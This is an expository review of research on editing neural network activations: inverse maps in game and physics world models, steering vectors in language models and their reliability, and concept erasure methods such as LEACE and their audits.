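With flipping, a disc's color can depend on many earlier moves, so it is useful for the network to assemble the board in one place. Without flipping, color depends only on who placed the disc. In the checkerboard version, color depends only on the square, and even a probe on an untrained network reads the board perfectly. Its training games never show what would happen if a disc had the other color, so training doesn't require the network to represent color separately from position.

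The failure with adjacent placement and no flipping is less complete than the table shows. When Brodjian and colleagues fitted the inverse map only to positions after 20 moves, its index rose to 0.86, but that map failed after 19 or 21 moves, when the other player was about to move. The map fitted to all steps also succeeded, with an index of 0.88, when the edit changed one black and one white disc and produced a position that a legal game could reach.

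The number of discs may account for part of this pattern. Without flipping or passing, each player has 12 discs after 20 moves, and the totals never differ by more than one. Changing the color of one disc makes them 13 and 11, which is impossible in such a game. A map fitted across many steps could use the totals to infer whose turn it is, so impossible totals might cause errors in its output. A map fitted to a single step doesn't need the totals, because it is always the same player's turn.

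### What the inverse map writes in Rayworld

The inverse map's success in Rayworld is surprising because it predicts the activations poorly. At the layers where it edited best, it explained only 32 to 58 percent of their variation (R²). Edits failed in the two Othello versions without flipping, even though the map explained 86 percent of the variation there.

In standard Rayworld, the discs' positions and velocities determine all earlier frames, so at any given step the state fully determines the activation. Missing information therefore doesn't explain the low fit. With 128 rays, R² stayed below 0.4 even for a map fitted to one step. Much of the map's error apparently has little effect on the next frame.

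Brodjian and colleagues argue that the map writes a partly drawn next frame rather than an abstract description of where the discs are. When they passed each layer's activation straight to the network's output step, a rough version of the next frame appeared after the third layer and most of it after the fifth. The inverse map's index rose similarly, from −0.23 before the first layer to 0.44 after the third and 0.57 after the fifth, then leveled off.

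Replacing part of the network's input gave similar evidence. Swapping the latest frame for one from the edited world gave an index of −0.09. Swapping the last two frames gave 0.36, and swapping the last three gave 0.63, about the same as the inverse map. The network seems to predict by shifting recent frames and refining the result. This would explain why a probe can recover the discs' coordinates, but changing those coordinates along the probe's direction does nothing useful.

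The way the probes described position also mattered. In a version with eight rays, replacing coordinates with categories based on which of the observer's rays a disc covers improved gradient steering from −0.07 to 0.46. Using evenly spaced squares on the ground raised it to between 0.35 and 0.39, even though probes read those squares much less accurately than they read coordinates. With five rays and ray-coverage categories, both probe editors succeeded, at 0.51 and 0.60, and the inverse map reached 0.91.

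The map might have memorized its training examples. To check, Brodjian and colleagues found the ten training states closest to the edited one, averaged their activations and wrote the average into the network. This lookup scored 0.33 in standard Rayworld, where the inverse map scored 0.59, and −0.09 in standard Othello, where the inverse map scored 0.81. The inverse map does more than look up neighbors, although with 16 or fewer rays the lookup was good enough to count as successful.

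For a best-case comparison, the team ran the network on the complete history of the edited world and copied the resulting activation into the original run. This gave an index of 0.91 and a fidelity of 0.84 in standard Rayworld, so the inverse map falls well short of the activation it is meant to predict. A separate network trained to draw the next frame directly from the state scored 0.61, about the same as the inverse map, which raises the possibility that the map does much of the drawing itself.

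### Causal states and a changing viewpoint

A network that predicts the future needs to keep only those facts about the past that affect its predictions. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction, calls the smallest sufficient summary the causal state. Two histories x and x′ belong to the same causal state if

P(future observations | x, u) = P(future observations | x′, u)

for every possible sequence u of future inputs, such as the directions in which a camera will point. In Othello, two orders of moves that lead to the same board with the same player to move belong to one causal state, because they allow exactly the same continuations. In the checkerboard version, the causal state needs to record which squares are full but not the colors of the discs.

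The causal state can be less detailed than the simulator's full state but never has to be more detailed, because the full state is always enough for the best prediction. Brodjian and colleagues suspect that the causal state is less detailed in Rayworld, and that the network doesn't need to represent distinctions that don't affect what a single observer will see. Their definition suggests that requiring the network to handle more possible inputs could help, because two histories would then have to agree on more possible futures before the network could treat them alike.

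They therefore trained networks to draw each frame from a new viewpoint. The network processed a frame before receiving the next viewpoint, then had to predict the next frame using only the activation it had already computed. That activation had to work for any viewpoint, which favors recording where the discs are over what one observer will see. With eight rays, probe injection improved from 0.21 to 0.55 and gradient steering from −0.07 to 0.42, so both now succeeded. With 128 rays, they reached only 0.20 and 0.14. The inverse map now worked only if it wrote to several layers at once, but then it scored 0.84.

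When the network could access all earlier frames after receiving the viewpoint, the benefit disappeared and the probe editors did worse than before, at −0.79 and −0.61. The theory predicts this loss, because such a network can delay computing what it needs until the viewpoint is available. But the successful networks differed from the original ones in both the unknown viewpoint and the restriction to a single activation. The team did not report a network with the restriction and a fixed viewpoint, so the restriction alone might account for some of the improvement. Showing the network more views was not enough, since probe edits still failed with five fixed observers, even though probes read the discs' positions almost perfectly.

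### Making an edit last

All these scores are for a single prediction. In a transformer, an edit to the latest activation soon fades because the network processes the original history again at the next step. In a small test on standard Rayworld, the inverse map's index fell from 0.61 at the edited step to −0.63 one step later. Brodjian and colleagues made edits last by rewriting the history. They worked out where the moved disc would have been at each earlier step, used the inverse map to write those states into the network, and used the network to generate a matching past. This method relies on motion that is easy to run backward, and small errors in the generated frames may accumulate.

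A recurrent network carries its activation from one step to the next, so an edit is more likely to last. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained a recurrent network with an activation of 192 numbers on two colliding objects. For 1,024 examples, they computed how changing one object's velocity changed the activation, and they kept the four directions that captured most of the differences. An affine map then used the current state and the requested change to predict how far to move the activation along each direction.

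After a single edit, the network ran for 12 steps without new input. Liu and Chen tested the method on three networks they had not used to develop it. Two met all the criteria for accurate motion, with and without collisions, and the third narrowly missed one. Random vectors of the same length failed in all three. The map also handled changes to both velocity components at once, although its training examples had changed only one. Unlike the inverse map, this method needed examples of edited worlds, and the network had also trained on such examples.

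Edits to position were less convincing. They passed the accuracy test in every network, but so did random vectors and Liu and Chen's identity baseline, which makes no edit. Without that baseline, the position edits would have looked successful. The shifts were apparently too small for the test to distinguish a successful edit from an unedited prediction.

These networks are tiny compared with current language models, and Brodjian and colleagues tested only one design, so recurrent or much deeper networks might behave differently. Their method also requires the exact state of the world for a very large number of activations. A simulator provides this automatically, but nobody has a comparable description of everything a language model represents while it processes a paragraph.

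### When adding a predicted difference is enough

Even in a simulator, part of the world's state can be hidden from the network. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses the example of a boat pushed by an unseen current. After the boat has taken one heading, the task is to predict where another heading would have led in the same current. A network trained to predict the next embedding can give only an average over all possible currents. The paper proves that no amount of ordinary data fixes this by itself, because the data never include two headings in the same current.

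The proposed solution is addition. Let z be the embedding of the current image, z₁ the embedding of what actually happened, a the action taken, a′ the alternative, and μ the trained network. The estimate is

z₁ + μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a)

The observed outcome already includes the effect of the current, and the difference between the two predictions gives the effect of changing the heading. A learned network computes this offset separately for each image and pair of actions, so it is not a fixed operation.

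On four simulators, applying the formula to physical quantities that a probe reads from the embeddings, such as positions, raised the share of variation explained in the true outcomes from 38–46 percent to 86–96 percent, with no further training of the network. Applied to the image embeddings themselves, the formula reached 73–94 percent. It also beat a predictor that had access to the exact simulator but not to the outcome.

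The formula is exact if the effects of the action and the hidden disturbance add up. If the two act as separate forces, the error is small over short times, because each can influence the other's effect only through the movement it has already caused. The formula fails at sudden contacts between objects and when the disturbance scales the action. Suppose worn motors deliver 90 percent of the commanded movement on average, but one particular motor delivers 80 percent. A command of 10 moves it 8 units, while the network predicts 9. For a command of 20, the network predicts 18, so the formula gives 8 + 18 − 9 = 17, but the motor would move 16.

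## Changing language model behaviour by editing activations

Researchers usually judge steering in language models by the text the model then generates, because no simulator can supply the correct activation for a sentence that should have been more truthful or more cheerful. The most common edit adds the same offset to the activations for every prompt. This often works on average, but on individual inputs it can fail or have the opposite of the intended effect. Researchers have tried to improve on it using better directions, curved paths and trained maps, with mixed results.

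### Adding a vector

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, introduced a method called activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate":

1. Run the model on both prompts, padded to the same number of tokens, and record the activations entering a chosen layer.
2. Subtract the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love".
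3. Multiply the difference by a coefficient, typically below 15.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the result at the same layer, and let the remaining layers continue as usual.

The model originally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In GPT-2-XL, a small OpenAI model from 2019, adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2 percent to more than 90 percent.

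The vector goes into the residual stream, the running total that carries information through the network. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as reading the stream and adding its own output to it. An added vector therefore stays in the stream unless later layers cancel it.

Contrastive activation addition, introduced by Nina Panickssery and colleagues, replaces the single pair with many examples. If μ₁ is the mean activation for examples that show the desired behavior and μ₀ the mean for examples that don't, an activation h becomes

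h + α(μ₁ − μ₀)

With α = 1, this moves the mean of the undesired examples onto the mean of the desired ones. When the examples come in pairs, μ₁ − μ₀ is the average difference within the pairs. Researchers usually choose the layer and the strength α by trial and error. A small α may have no visible effect, and a large one damages the text. When Turner and colleagues used a vector to make the language model OPT less toxic, its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but its disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

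### Why one vector works on some inputs and not others

*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence on how reliably steering works. A vector's effect varied greatly between inputs and was sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Many behaviours did not respond at any layer or strength. Function vectors, a related method, did well on tasks such as translation but pushed text away from the requested sentiment. Steering also tended to make answers worse, in some cases reducing performance on complex questions as much as halving the computation used to train the model would.

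To find out why, Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested mean-difference vectors in Meta's Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. Each vector came from 250 pairs of answers. On 500 other questions, Braun measured how much the vector raised the model's preference for the answer that matched the behavior, and how often it lowered that preference.

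Two properties of the training activations predicted success. One was directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual differences it averages. The other was how well the two kinds of activation separate along the steering vector. After projecting them onto it, Braun computed

d′ = |m₁ − m₀| / √((s₁² + s₀²)/2)

where m₁ and m₀ are the means of the two groups and s₁² and s₀² their variances. Sets of questions with higher agreement or a higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer reversals. Anyone can compute both numbers before steering anything.

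Too little data doesn't explain the failures, because for most of the sets, a vector made from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one made from 500. Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, which produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well.

Braun concludes that a single vector is too simple for behaviors the model represents nonlinearly. Scattered differences are consistent with this, but they could also mean that the model barely represents the behavior or that the questions in a set have little in common. In those cases, a more flexible map might do no better. Braun tested only mean-difference vectors, so the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

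### Detecting a concept and changing it

The direction a probe uses to detect truthfulness or sentiment could also be used for steering, but the best direction for detection generally differs from the mean difference.

A linear probe w gives each activation the score w · h. Let Δμ be the mean difference μ₁ − μ₀, and let Σ be the within-class covariance, which records how activations vary among examples of the same class. The average scores of the two classes differ by w · Δμ, and the scores within a class have variance wᵀΣw. A good probe makes the first large compared with the second, so it maximizes

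(w · Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that Σw must be proportional to Δμ. If Σ has an inverse, this gives

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

This direction is known as Fisher's linear discriminant. It matches the mean difference if activations vary equally in every direction, but usually not otherwise.

For example, suppose true statements score 2 higher than false ones on the first of two coordinates and the same on the second. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because the topic affects them together. The best probe is then (1, −0.9), which subtracts 0.9 times the second coordinate to cancel most of the topic's effect on the first. If the distributions are Gaussian, this probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the mean difference. But as in the rainfall and elevation example,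 adding the probe's direction to an activation also changes the second coordinate, which should stay the same.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used a family of directions that runs from a probe to the mean difference:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

A small λ gives a direction close to the probe, and a very large one gives the mean difference. Adding λI also makes the estimated Σ invertible, which it otherwise isn't with thousands of coordinates and fewer examples.

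For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the likelihood of a true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they used Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses and measured the odds of positive words against negative ones. Stronger steering changes the model's predictions more overall, so they compared directions at strengths that disturbed its predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences equally. This prevents a direction from scoring better just because it was applied more strongly, though it doesn't guarantee equal disturbance on the task itself.

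Detection was best when λ was close to the average variance per coordinate. At that setting, the probe ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 percent for the mean difference. Steering was strongest when λ was 10 to 316 times as large. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best probe was. These are not 60 independent tests, since the layers of one model are similar, but the pattern also held in a separate check that used the same texts for probing and steering.

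How well a probe steers a model compared with the mean difference depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21 to 64 percent of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, it had 99 to 111 percent.

The best direction for steering also depended on the task and the texts used. On new reviews, a direction between the probe and the mean difference steered sentiment 27 to 56 percent more strongly than the mean difference did. When Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. For truthfulness, no direction clearly beat the mean difference. There is good evidence against assuming that a probe will steer well, but no good evidence for any particular direction between the probe and the mean difference.

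### Steering along a curve

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that activations lie on curved surfaces, so adding a fixed vector can move them into a region the model does not normally use.

To measure this curvature, they trained neural networks to compress activations into a few coordinates and reconstruct them. For 500 random pairs of activations per concept, they computed

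R = length of the shortest path along the learned surface / straight-line distance

On a flat surface, R, the ratio of path length to straight-line distance, should be 1. Many pairs had much higher ratios, and the ratios differed between concepts. But the path length is measured in the space of activations and the straight-line distance in the compressed coordinates, so R would also be above 1 for a flat surface that the reconstruction merely stretches. The path length also grows where the trained networks disagree, so a high R is only weak evidence of curvature.

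Their steering method uses kernel PCA, a nonlinear version of principal component analysis (PCA). Ordinary PCA needs only the dot products between examples. Kernel PCA replaces each dot product with another function, here

k(x, y) = (x · y + γ)ᵖ

with p equal to 2 or 3. This amounts to adding products of coordinates to each activation before running PCA, so a straight line in the new coordinates can be a curve in the original ones. Curveball steering then works as follows:

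1. Fit kernel PCA to activations from both classes, which gives a function φ from activations to a small set of new coordinates.
2. Average each class in the new coordinates, and scale the difference between the averages to length 1. Call the result z.
3. For each new token, convert its activation h to φ(h), then convert φ(h) back with an approximate inverse φ⁻¹. The difference between h and the reconstruction is the part that the new coordinates miss.
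4. Add αz to φ(h), convert the result back, and restore the missing part.

Altogether, h becomes

h + φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αz) − φ⁻¹(φ(h))

With p = 1, the last two terms always differ by the same vector and the method reduces to linear steering. With a higher p, the step depends on where h starts. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses the same kind of formula for image generators, but a neural network learns the path.

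Raval and colleagues compared Curveball steering with the mean difference in two small models. The table gives the largest change each method achieved. Changes are in percentage points for multiple-choice questions and in points for open-ended answers, which a language model judge scored out of 100.

| Property | Llama-3.2-1B: linear | Llama-3.2-1B: Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini: linear | Phi-3.5-mini: Curveball |
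|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness (choice) | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Wealth-seeking (choice) | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Power-seeking (choice) | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Accepting correction (choice) | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Humor (open-ended) | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness (open-ended) | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excitement (open-ended) | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness (open-ended) | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

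The advantage they describe as consistent holds mainly for the multiple-choice questions, where Curveball won seven of eight comparisons. For open-ended answers, the mean difference won or tied five of eight. The scores also compare the methods' maximum effects, not their effects when side effects are equal.

Raval and colleagues propose choosing between Curveball and the mean difference by measuring how strongly the length of Curveball's steps correlates with an activation's distance from its paired target. In Llama, the correlation was between 0.38 and 0.54 for self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking, where Curveball worked better. It was −0.42 for accepting correction and between 0 and 0.14 for the four open-ended traits, where the mean difference worked better in all but one comparison. The proposal would need testing on new concepts and models, especially since Curveball did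 best on accepting correction in Phi.

### Fitting a map between activations

Another option is to fit a map from before-and-after pairs, as for negated sentences. One runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ in the property, records the activations h and h′, and fits

h′ ≈ h + Dh + b

Ridge regression chooses the matrix D and the vector b that minimize the squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared entries of D. With a very large λ, D shrinks to zero and b becomes the average of h′ − h, so the fitted map is mean-difference steering. Lowering λ lets the edit depend on the activation it starts from. If the penalty applied to the whole matrix I + D instead of D, a large λ would turn every activation into nearly the same average target and erase most of the information from the prompt.

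The choice of λ depends largely on the amount of data. For an activation with 4,096 coordinates, D has about 17 million entries. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) notes that AlphaSteer, a method that learns a transformation of this size, tends to overfit when data are scarce.

Sadeghi and Becker used ridge regression to carry directions from one language model to another. For each ordered pair of models, they fitted an affine map on 12,800 neutral texts, with no labels for truthfulness or sentiment:

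h_B ≈ M h_A + c

If h_B ≈ M h_A + c maps model A's activations to model B's, a mean difference δ from model A becomes Mδ in model B, because the constant c cancels in the subtraction. Moving a probe w from model A to model B requires a map in the opposite direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + e. Substituting this into the probe's score w · h_A gives (Nᵀw) · h_B plus a constant, so Nᵀw is the corresponding probe in model B.

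The carried probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance accuracy of the target model's own probes. The carried mean differences had 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the target's own, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance. The maps fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which may account for some of the lost steering effect. Still, an affine map fitted without examples of the concept transferred a useful part of it.

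Many other methods adapt the edit to the input. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) lists methods that rotate activations, move them in several steps, or use one network to generate the edit for another. *IDEEA* (2026) clusters the activations of each class and matches each cluster in one class with one in the other, which gives several steering directions. One version uses the direction for the cluster nearest to the current activation, much as Fu and colleagues used a different matrix for each group of word pairs. This version requires no training beyond the clustering.

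### Comparison with prompting

Many of these methods aim at something a user could simply ask for. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, therefore compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts in two models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave each method up to 144 training examples per concept, half of which expressed it. A language model then rated the answers from 0 to 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is

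3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. A vector that makes the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge and ignore the question therefore gets no credit. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and scored the best one on the other half.

| Method | Detecting the concept (0.5 is chance) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
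| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The probe and the mean difference detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference steered much better, as in Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness test.

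Training produced both the best and the worst steering vectors. Wu and colleagues trained the supervised steering vector to make the desired answers more likely. ReFT-r1, which they trained both for that goal and to detect the concept, scored about 20 times as high. The supervised vector had no fixed length and was trained to work at one strength, so rescaling it for the test may have lowered its score. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) also found that the training objective makes a large difference, and that vectors applied only to the prompt worked better than vectors applied throughout the text.

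Prompting scored highest, and its lead was much larger on the bigger model. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that this comparison can seem unfair, because developers trained these models to follow instructions. In Turner and colleagues' toxicity test, which used an older model without such training, a prompt raised toxicity from 0.134 to 0.200.

Jørgensen and Hansen also dispute the low score for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and fixing how strongly a direction contributes can steer the model. They matched directions to human-labeled forum posts, set a separate strength for each, and came close to LoRA's score, though not to prompting's. But they kept only well-matched directions that seemed likely to affect the output, so their test cases were easier than a fixed list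 of 500 concepts.

More complex edits have since scored higher than the mean difference under the same scoring system. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) computes an edit through repeated small adjustments instead of using one vector for every question. This method scored highest on five of six kinds of educational task. On tasks that call for understanding, it scored 0.950, compared with 0.752 for the mean difference. Adjusting the activations directly, without a sparse autoencoder, scored 0.907, so most of the improvement came from the optimization.

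A map between activations has done less well than the mean difference. Activation Transport fits an affine map that moves activations without the concept so that, as a group, they match activations with it, much as CellOT does for cells. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Activation Transport, applied at a single layer, scored 0.144 on the smaller Gemma model and 0.270 on the larger one. The mean difference scored 0.178 and 0.322 at the same layer.

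### Steering toward correct answers

Steering a model toward correct answers is harder than steering it toward a topic or a tone. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. A probe could partly predict from the first 48 tokens of reasoning whether the final answer would be correct. Given a correct and an incorrect answer to the same logic question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74 percent of the time.

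Kirin then tried to make correct answers more common by adding a direction to the activations, and chose it in seven ways:

- the probe's own direction
- a rescaled version of it
- the gradient of a probe's score
- the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers
- a trained adapter derived from a classifier
- an adapter trained to make the correct answer more likely
- an adapter trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the whole output

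None of the activation edits consistently increased success on new questions, although they did change the output. The adapter trained by reinforcement learning earned more reward during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same length.

These tests were small and used one model, so they don't rule out a modest gain. But there is reason to expect difficulty, because the correct answer to Kirin's logic questions may be "true", "false" or "unknown". A vector for correctness would have to push toward different answers for different questions, while a vector for cheerfulness can always push the same way.

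Sadeghi and Becker found something similar when they steered models toward saying "I don't know". They asked 4,000 factual questions and sampled several answers to each. When a model's wrong answers varied between samples, steering made it decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often. When it repeated the same wrong answer, the increase was only 2 to 5 points. Some wrong answers also became correct, but steering in a random direction corrected about as many, so the vector itself didn't help the model find the right answer.

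Sadeghi and Becker found a probe useful for deciding when to steer. They compared steering every question with steering only those the probe flagged, at strengths that lost the same number of correct answers. With the probe, abstention on uncertain errors rose by 29 points instead of 25 in Llama, 25 instead of 12 in Qwen and 17 instead of 15 in Gemma. Every flagged question received the same vector, so the benefit came from choosing which questions to steer.

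### When a trained map has beaten prompting

The clearest success for a learned map is FLAS, which Jin and colleagues trained on about 16,000 concepts. A neural network v receives the current activation h, a time t and a written description of the concept c. It moves the activation in N small steps:

h becomes h + (T/N) v(h, t, c)

The total time T sets the strength. The direction can change at every step and differ between tokens. If v always returned the same vector for a concept, the method would be ordinary steering.

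Jin and colleagues inserted the network's output into the language model and adjusted the network until the model assigned a high probability to text that expressed the concept. They did not train the network to reproduce target activations. They also varied T during training so that one strength could later be used for all concepts. On concepts absent from training, FLAS scored 1.015 with Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.762 for prompting. With Gemma-2-9B, FLAS scored 1.113 and prompting 1.091, nearly a tie.

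Jin and colleagues credit the curved, multi-step path, but that explains only part of the result. With a single step, FLAS still beat prompting on the smaller model, scoring 0.837. Two steps raised the score to 0.970 and three to 1.015, and further steps brought no significant gain. A single step can still depend on the activation and the token, so this comparison doesn't show whether one fixed vector per concept would be enough. HyperSteer, which uses a trained network to generate a steering vector, scored 0.608.

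FLAS outperformed prompting on new concepts only after training on somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts, and its score was still rising at 16,000. It has 97.6 million trained parameters for the smaller model. The new concepts came from the same synthetic collection as the training concepts, so FLAS had been trained to produce the kind of answer that the benchmark rewards. These results don't measure how well it would handle ordinary requests.

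Training can still improve on the mean difference with far less data. In AxBench, ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the mean difference with 144 examples per concept. Like FLAS, it was trained on how its edits changed the model's text, while Activation Transport, which was trained only to match activations, did no better than the mean difference at the same layer. Training on the output isn't sufficient, because the supervised steering vector and two of Kirin's adapters were also trained this way and failed. For a single attribute such as sentiment, with a few hundred examples, the mean difference is a sensible first choice. A trained map needs to beat both the mean difference and a plain prompt on new inputs.

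## Auditing an edited embedding

An edit can pass its designers' test without doing what they think it does. Researchers who re-examined such edits found that another probe could recover properties that had supposedly been erased, and that some steering vectors acted on an answer's letter label instead of its meaning. They also showed that a flexible map can itself produce results credited to the network. The controls they used can also be used to check a new edit before anyone relies on it.

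### Gender in "debiased" word vectors

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether removing the gender direction from word vectors, as *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* does, also removes the information about gender. They took the 1,000 words most strongly associated with gender before the edit, half male and half female, and sorted the edited vectors into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on the edited vectors of 1,000 strongly associated words predicted the original associations of 4,000 others with 88.9 percent accuracy.

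The edit changes a word's position relative to "he" and "she" but hardly changes its similarity to most other words. "Nurse" therefore stays near "receptionist" and "caregiver", and a reader can still infer the old gender association from these neighbors.

Gonen and Goldberg also tested vectors that another team had trained to concentrate gender in the last coordinate, which users could then drop. The clusters matched for 85.6 percent of the words, and the classifier was 96.5 percent accurate. This second method looks better than the first by clustering but worse by classification, so an audit that used only one of these tests could have ranked either method first, depending on the test. Both tests used words with unusually strong associations, so accuracy would probably be lower on typical words.

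### What linear erasure guarantees

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the hand-picked direction with an exact condition. They proved that no linear reader can predict a property better than a constant guess if and only if the average embedding is the same for every value of the property. For a group of embeddings that share a value, a linear reader's average output equals its output for the group's average embedding. If these average embeddings are equal, every group gets the same average output, and variation around it cannot reduce a convex loss such as squared error.

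For a property with two values, let δ be the difference between the two group averages, μ the overall average, Σ the covariance matrix of the embeddings, and w = Σ⁻¹δ. The edit is then

r(x) = x − [w · (x − μ) / (w · δ)] δ

The vector w points in the same direction as the best linear probe from the discussion of steering, and δ is the mean difference. LEACE thus measures the property with the probe and removes it along the mean difference. LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the embeddings of any affine edit that meets the condition.

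The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose one group's embeddings are all 0, while half of the other group's are −1 and half are 1. Both groups average 0, but squaring the coordinate separates them perfectly. The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to fit the edit.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both gaps on photographs of faces, using four encoders and attributes such as smiling. The score was how often a probe ranked an image with the erased attribute above one without it. On the fitting data, a linear probe scored exactly 50 percent. LEACE guarantees that result, so testing on the fitting data can't reveal a leak. On photographs of new people, linear probes scored 54 to 55 percent and a small neural network scored 86 to 90 percent.

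Even a linear classifier can restore a bias after an embedding is edited to reduce it. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from embeddings of short biographies, then tested them with a classifier that predicts professions. The gap between how often it correctly identified women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while its accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. When they refitted the classifier on the edited embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing almost two thirds of the improvement. LEACE doesn't prevent this because it equalizes women's and men's average embeddings over all biographies, while the gap compares women and men within each profession.

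### When the property is tied to the task

He and colleagues studied a case in which this distinction matters for privacy. A hospital wants to share embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, without revealing which patients had a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. In their 19,237 X-rays, 88 percent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without one. Someone who knew only the diagnosis would therefore score 88.6 percent at ranking images with a tube above images without one.

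After LEACE, the embeddings still contained a good deal of information about treatment that the diagnosis did not. Among images with the same diagnosis, an attacker scored 77.1 percent, down from 87.0 percent before the edit. Across all images, an attacker with only the embeddings scored 80.4 percent, which could make the edit look safe because the diagnosis alone gives a higher score.

The edit also lowered a linear classifier's performance at detecting collapsed lungs from 90.7 to 73.1 percent. Suppose a linear score is higher by d, on average, when the lung has collapsed, with or without a tube. Because collapsed lungs are 77 percentage points more common in images with a tube, those images would score 0.77d higher on average than the rest. LEACE makes the two averages equal, so it has to lower the scores of images with a tube by 0.77d. A collapsed lung with a tube then scores, on average,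 only 0.23d above a healthy lung without one.

He and colleagues propose equalizing the averages within each diagnosis. This raised the linear classifier's score to 86.5 percent and left the attacker's score within a diagnosis almost unchanged, at 76.7 percent. It did not stop the nonlinear attacker either. The figures for healthy lungs with a tube are rough, because each test set had only 34 such images.

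### Erasing a property from nonlinear readers

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, trained an encoder to compress an embedding x into a code e(x), and a decoder d to rebuild x from the code and the value c of the property. The training minimizes

average of ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ · (dependence between e(x) and c)

The decoder receives c separately, so the code doesn't need to contain it. The code is the erased embedding. Simai and colleagues prove that it contains everything except the property if these conditions hold:

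- The property and the rest of the input's content are statistically independent, and every combination of them gives a different embedding.
- The decoder reconstructs every embedding perfectly.
- The code is independent of the property in the whole population, and not just in the training sample.

The last condition is enough to prevent any reader, linear or nonlinear, from recovering the removed information. The other conditions ensure that nothing else is lost. Training on a finite sample doesn't guarantee any of these conditions.

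On BERT embeddings of biographies, a nonlinear probe predicted gender from the code with about 56 percent accuracy, compared with 53.7 percent for always guessing the more common gender. Another probe predicted profession with 74 percent accuracy, compared with at most 61 percent for the best earlier method at a similar level of erasure. On embeddings from a Llama model, the gender probe was still about 63 percent accurate. Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

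Better training wouldn't solve the X-ray problem, because the tube and the diagnosis aren't independent. He and colleagues prove that if an embedding is useful for predicting a diagnosis associated with tubes, and is independent of tubes overall, it must contain some information about tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

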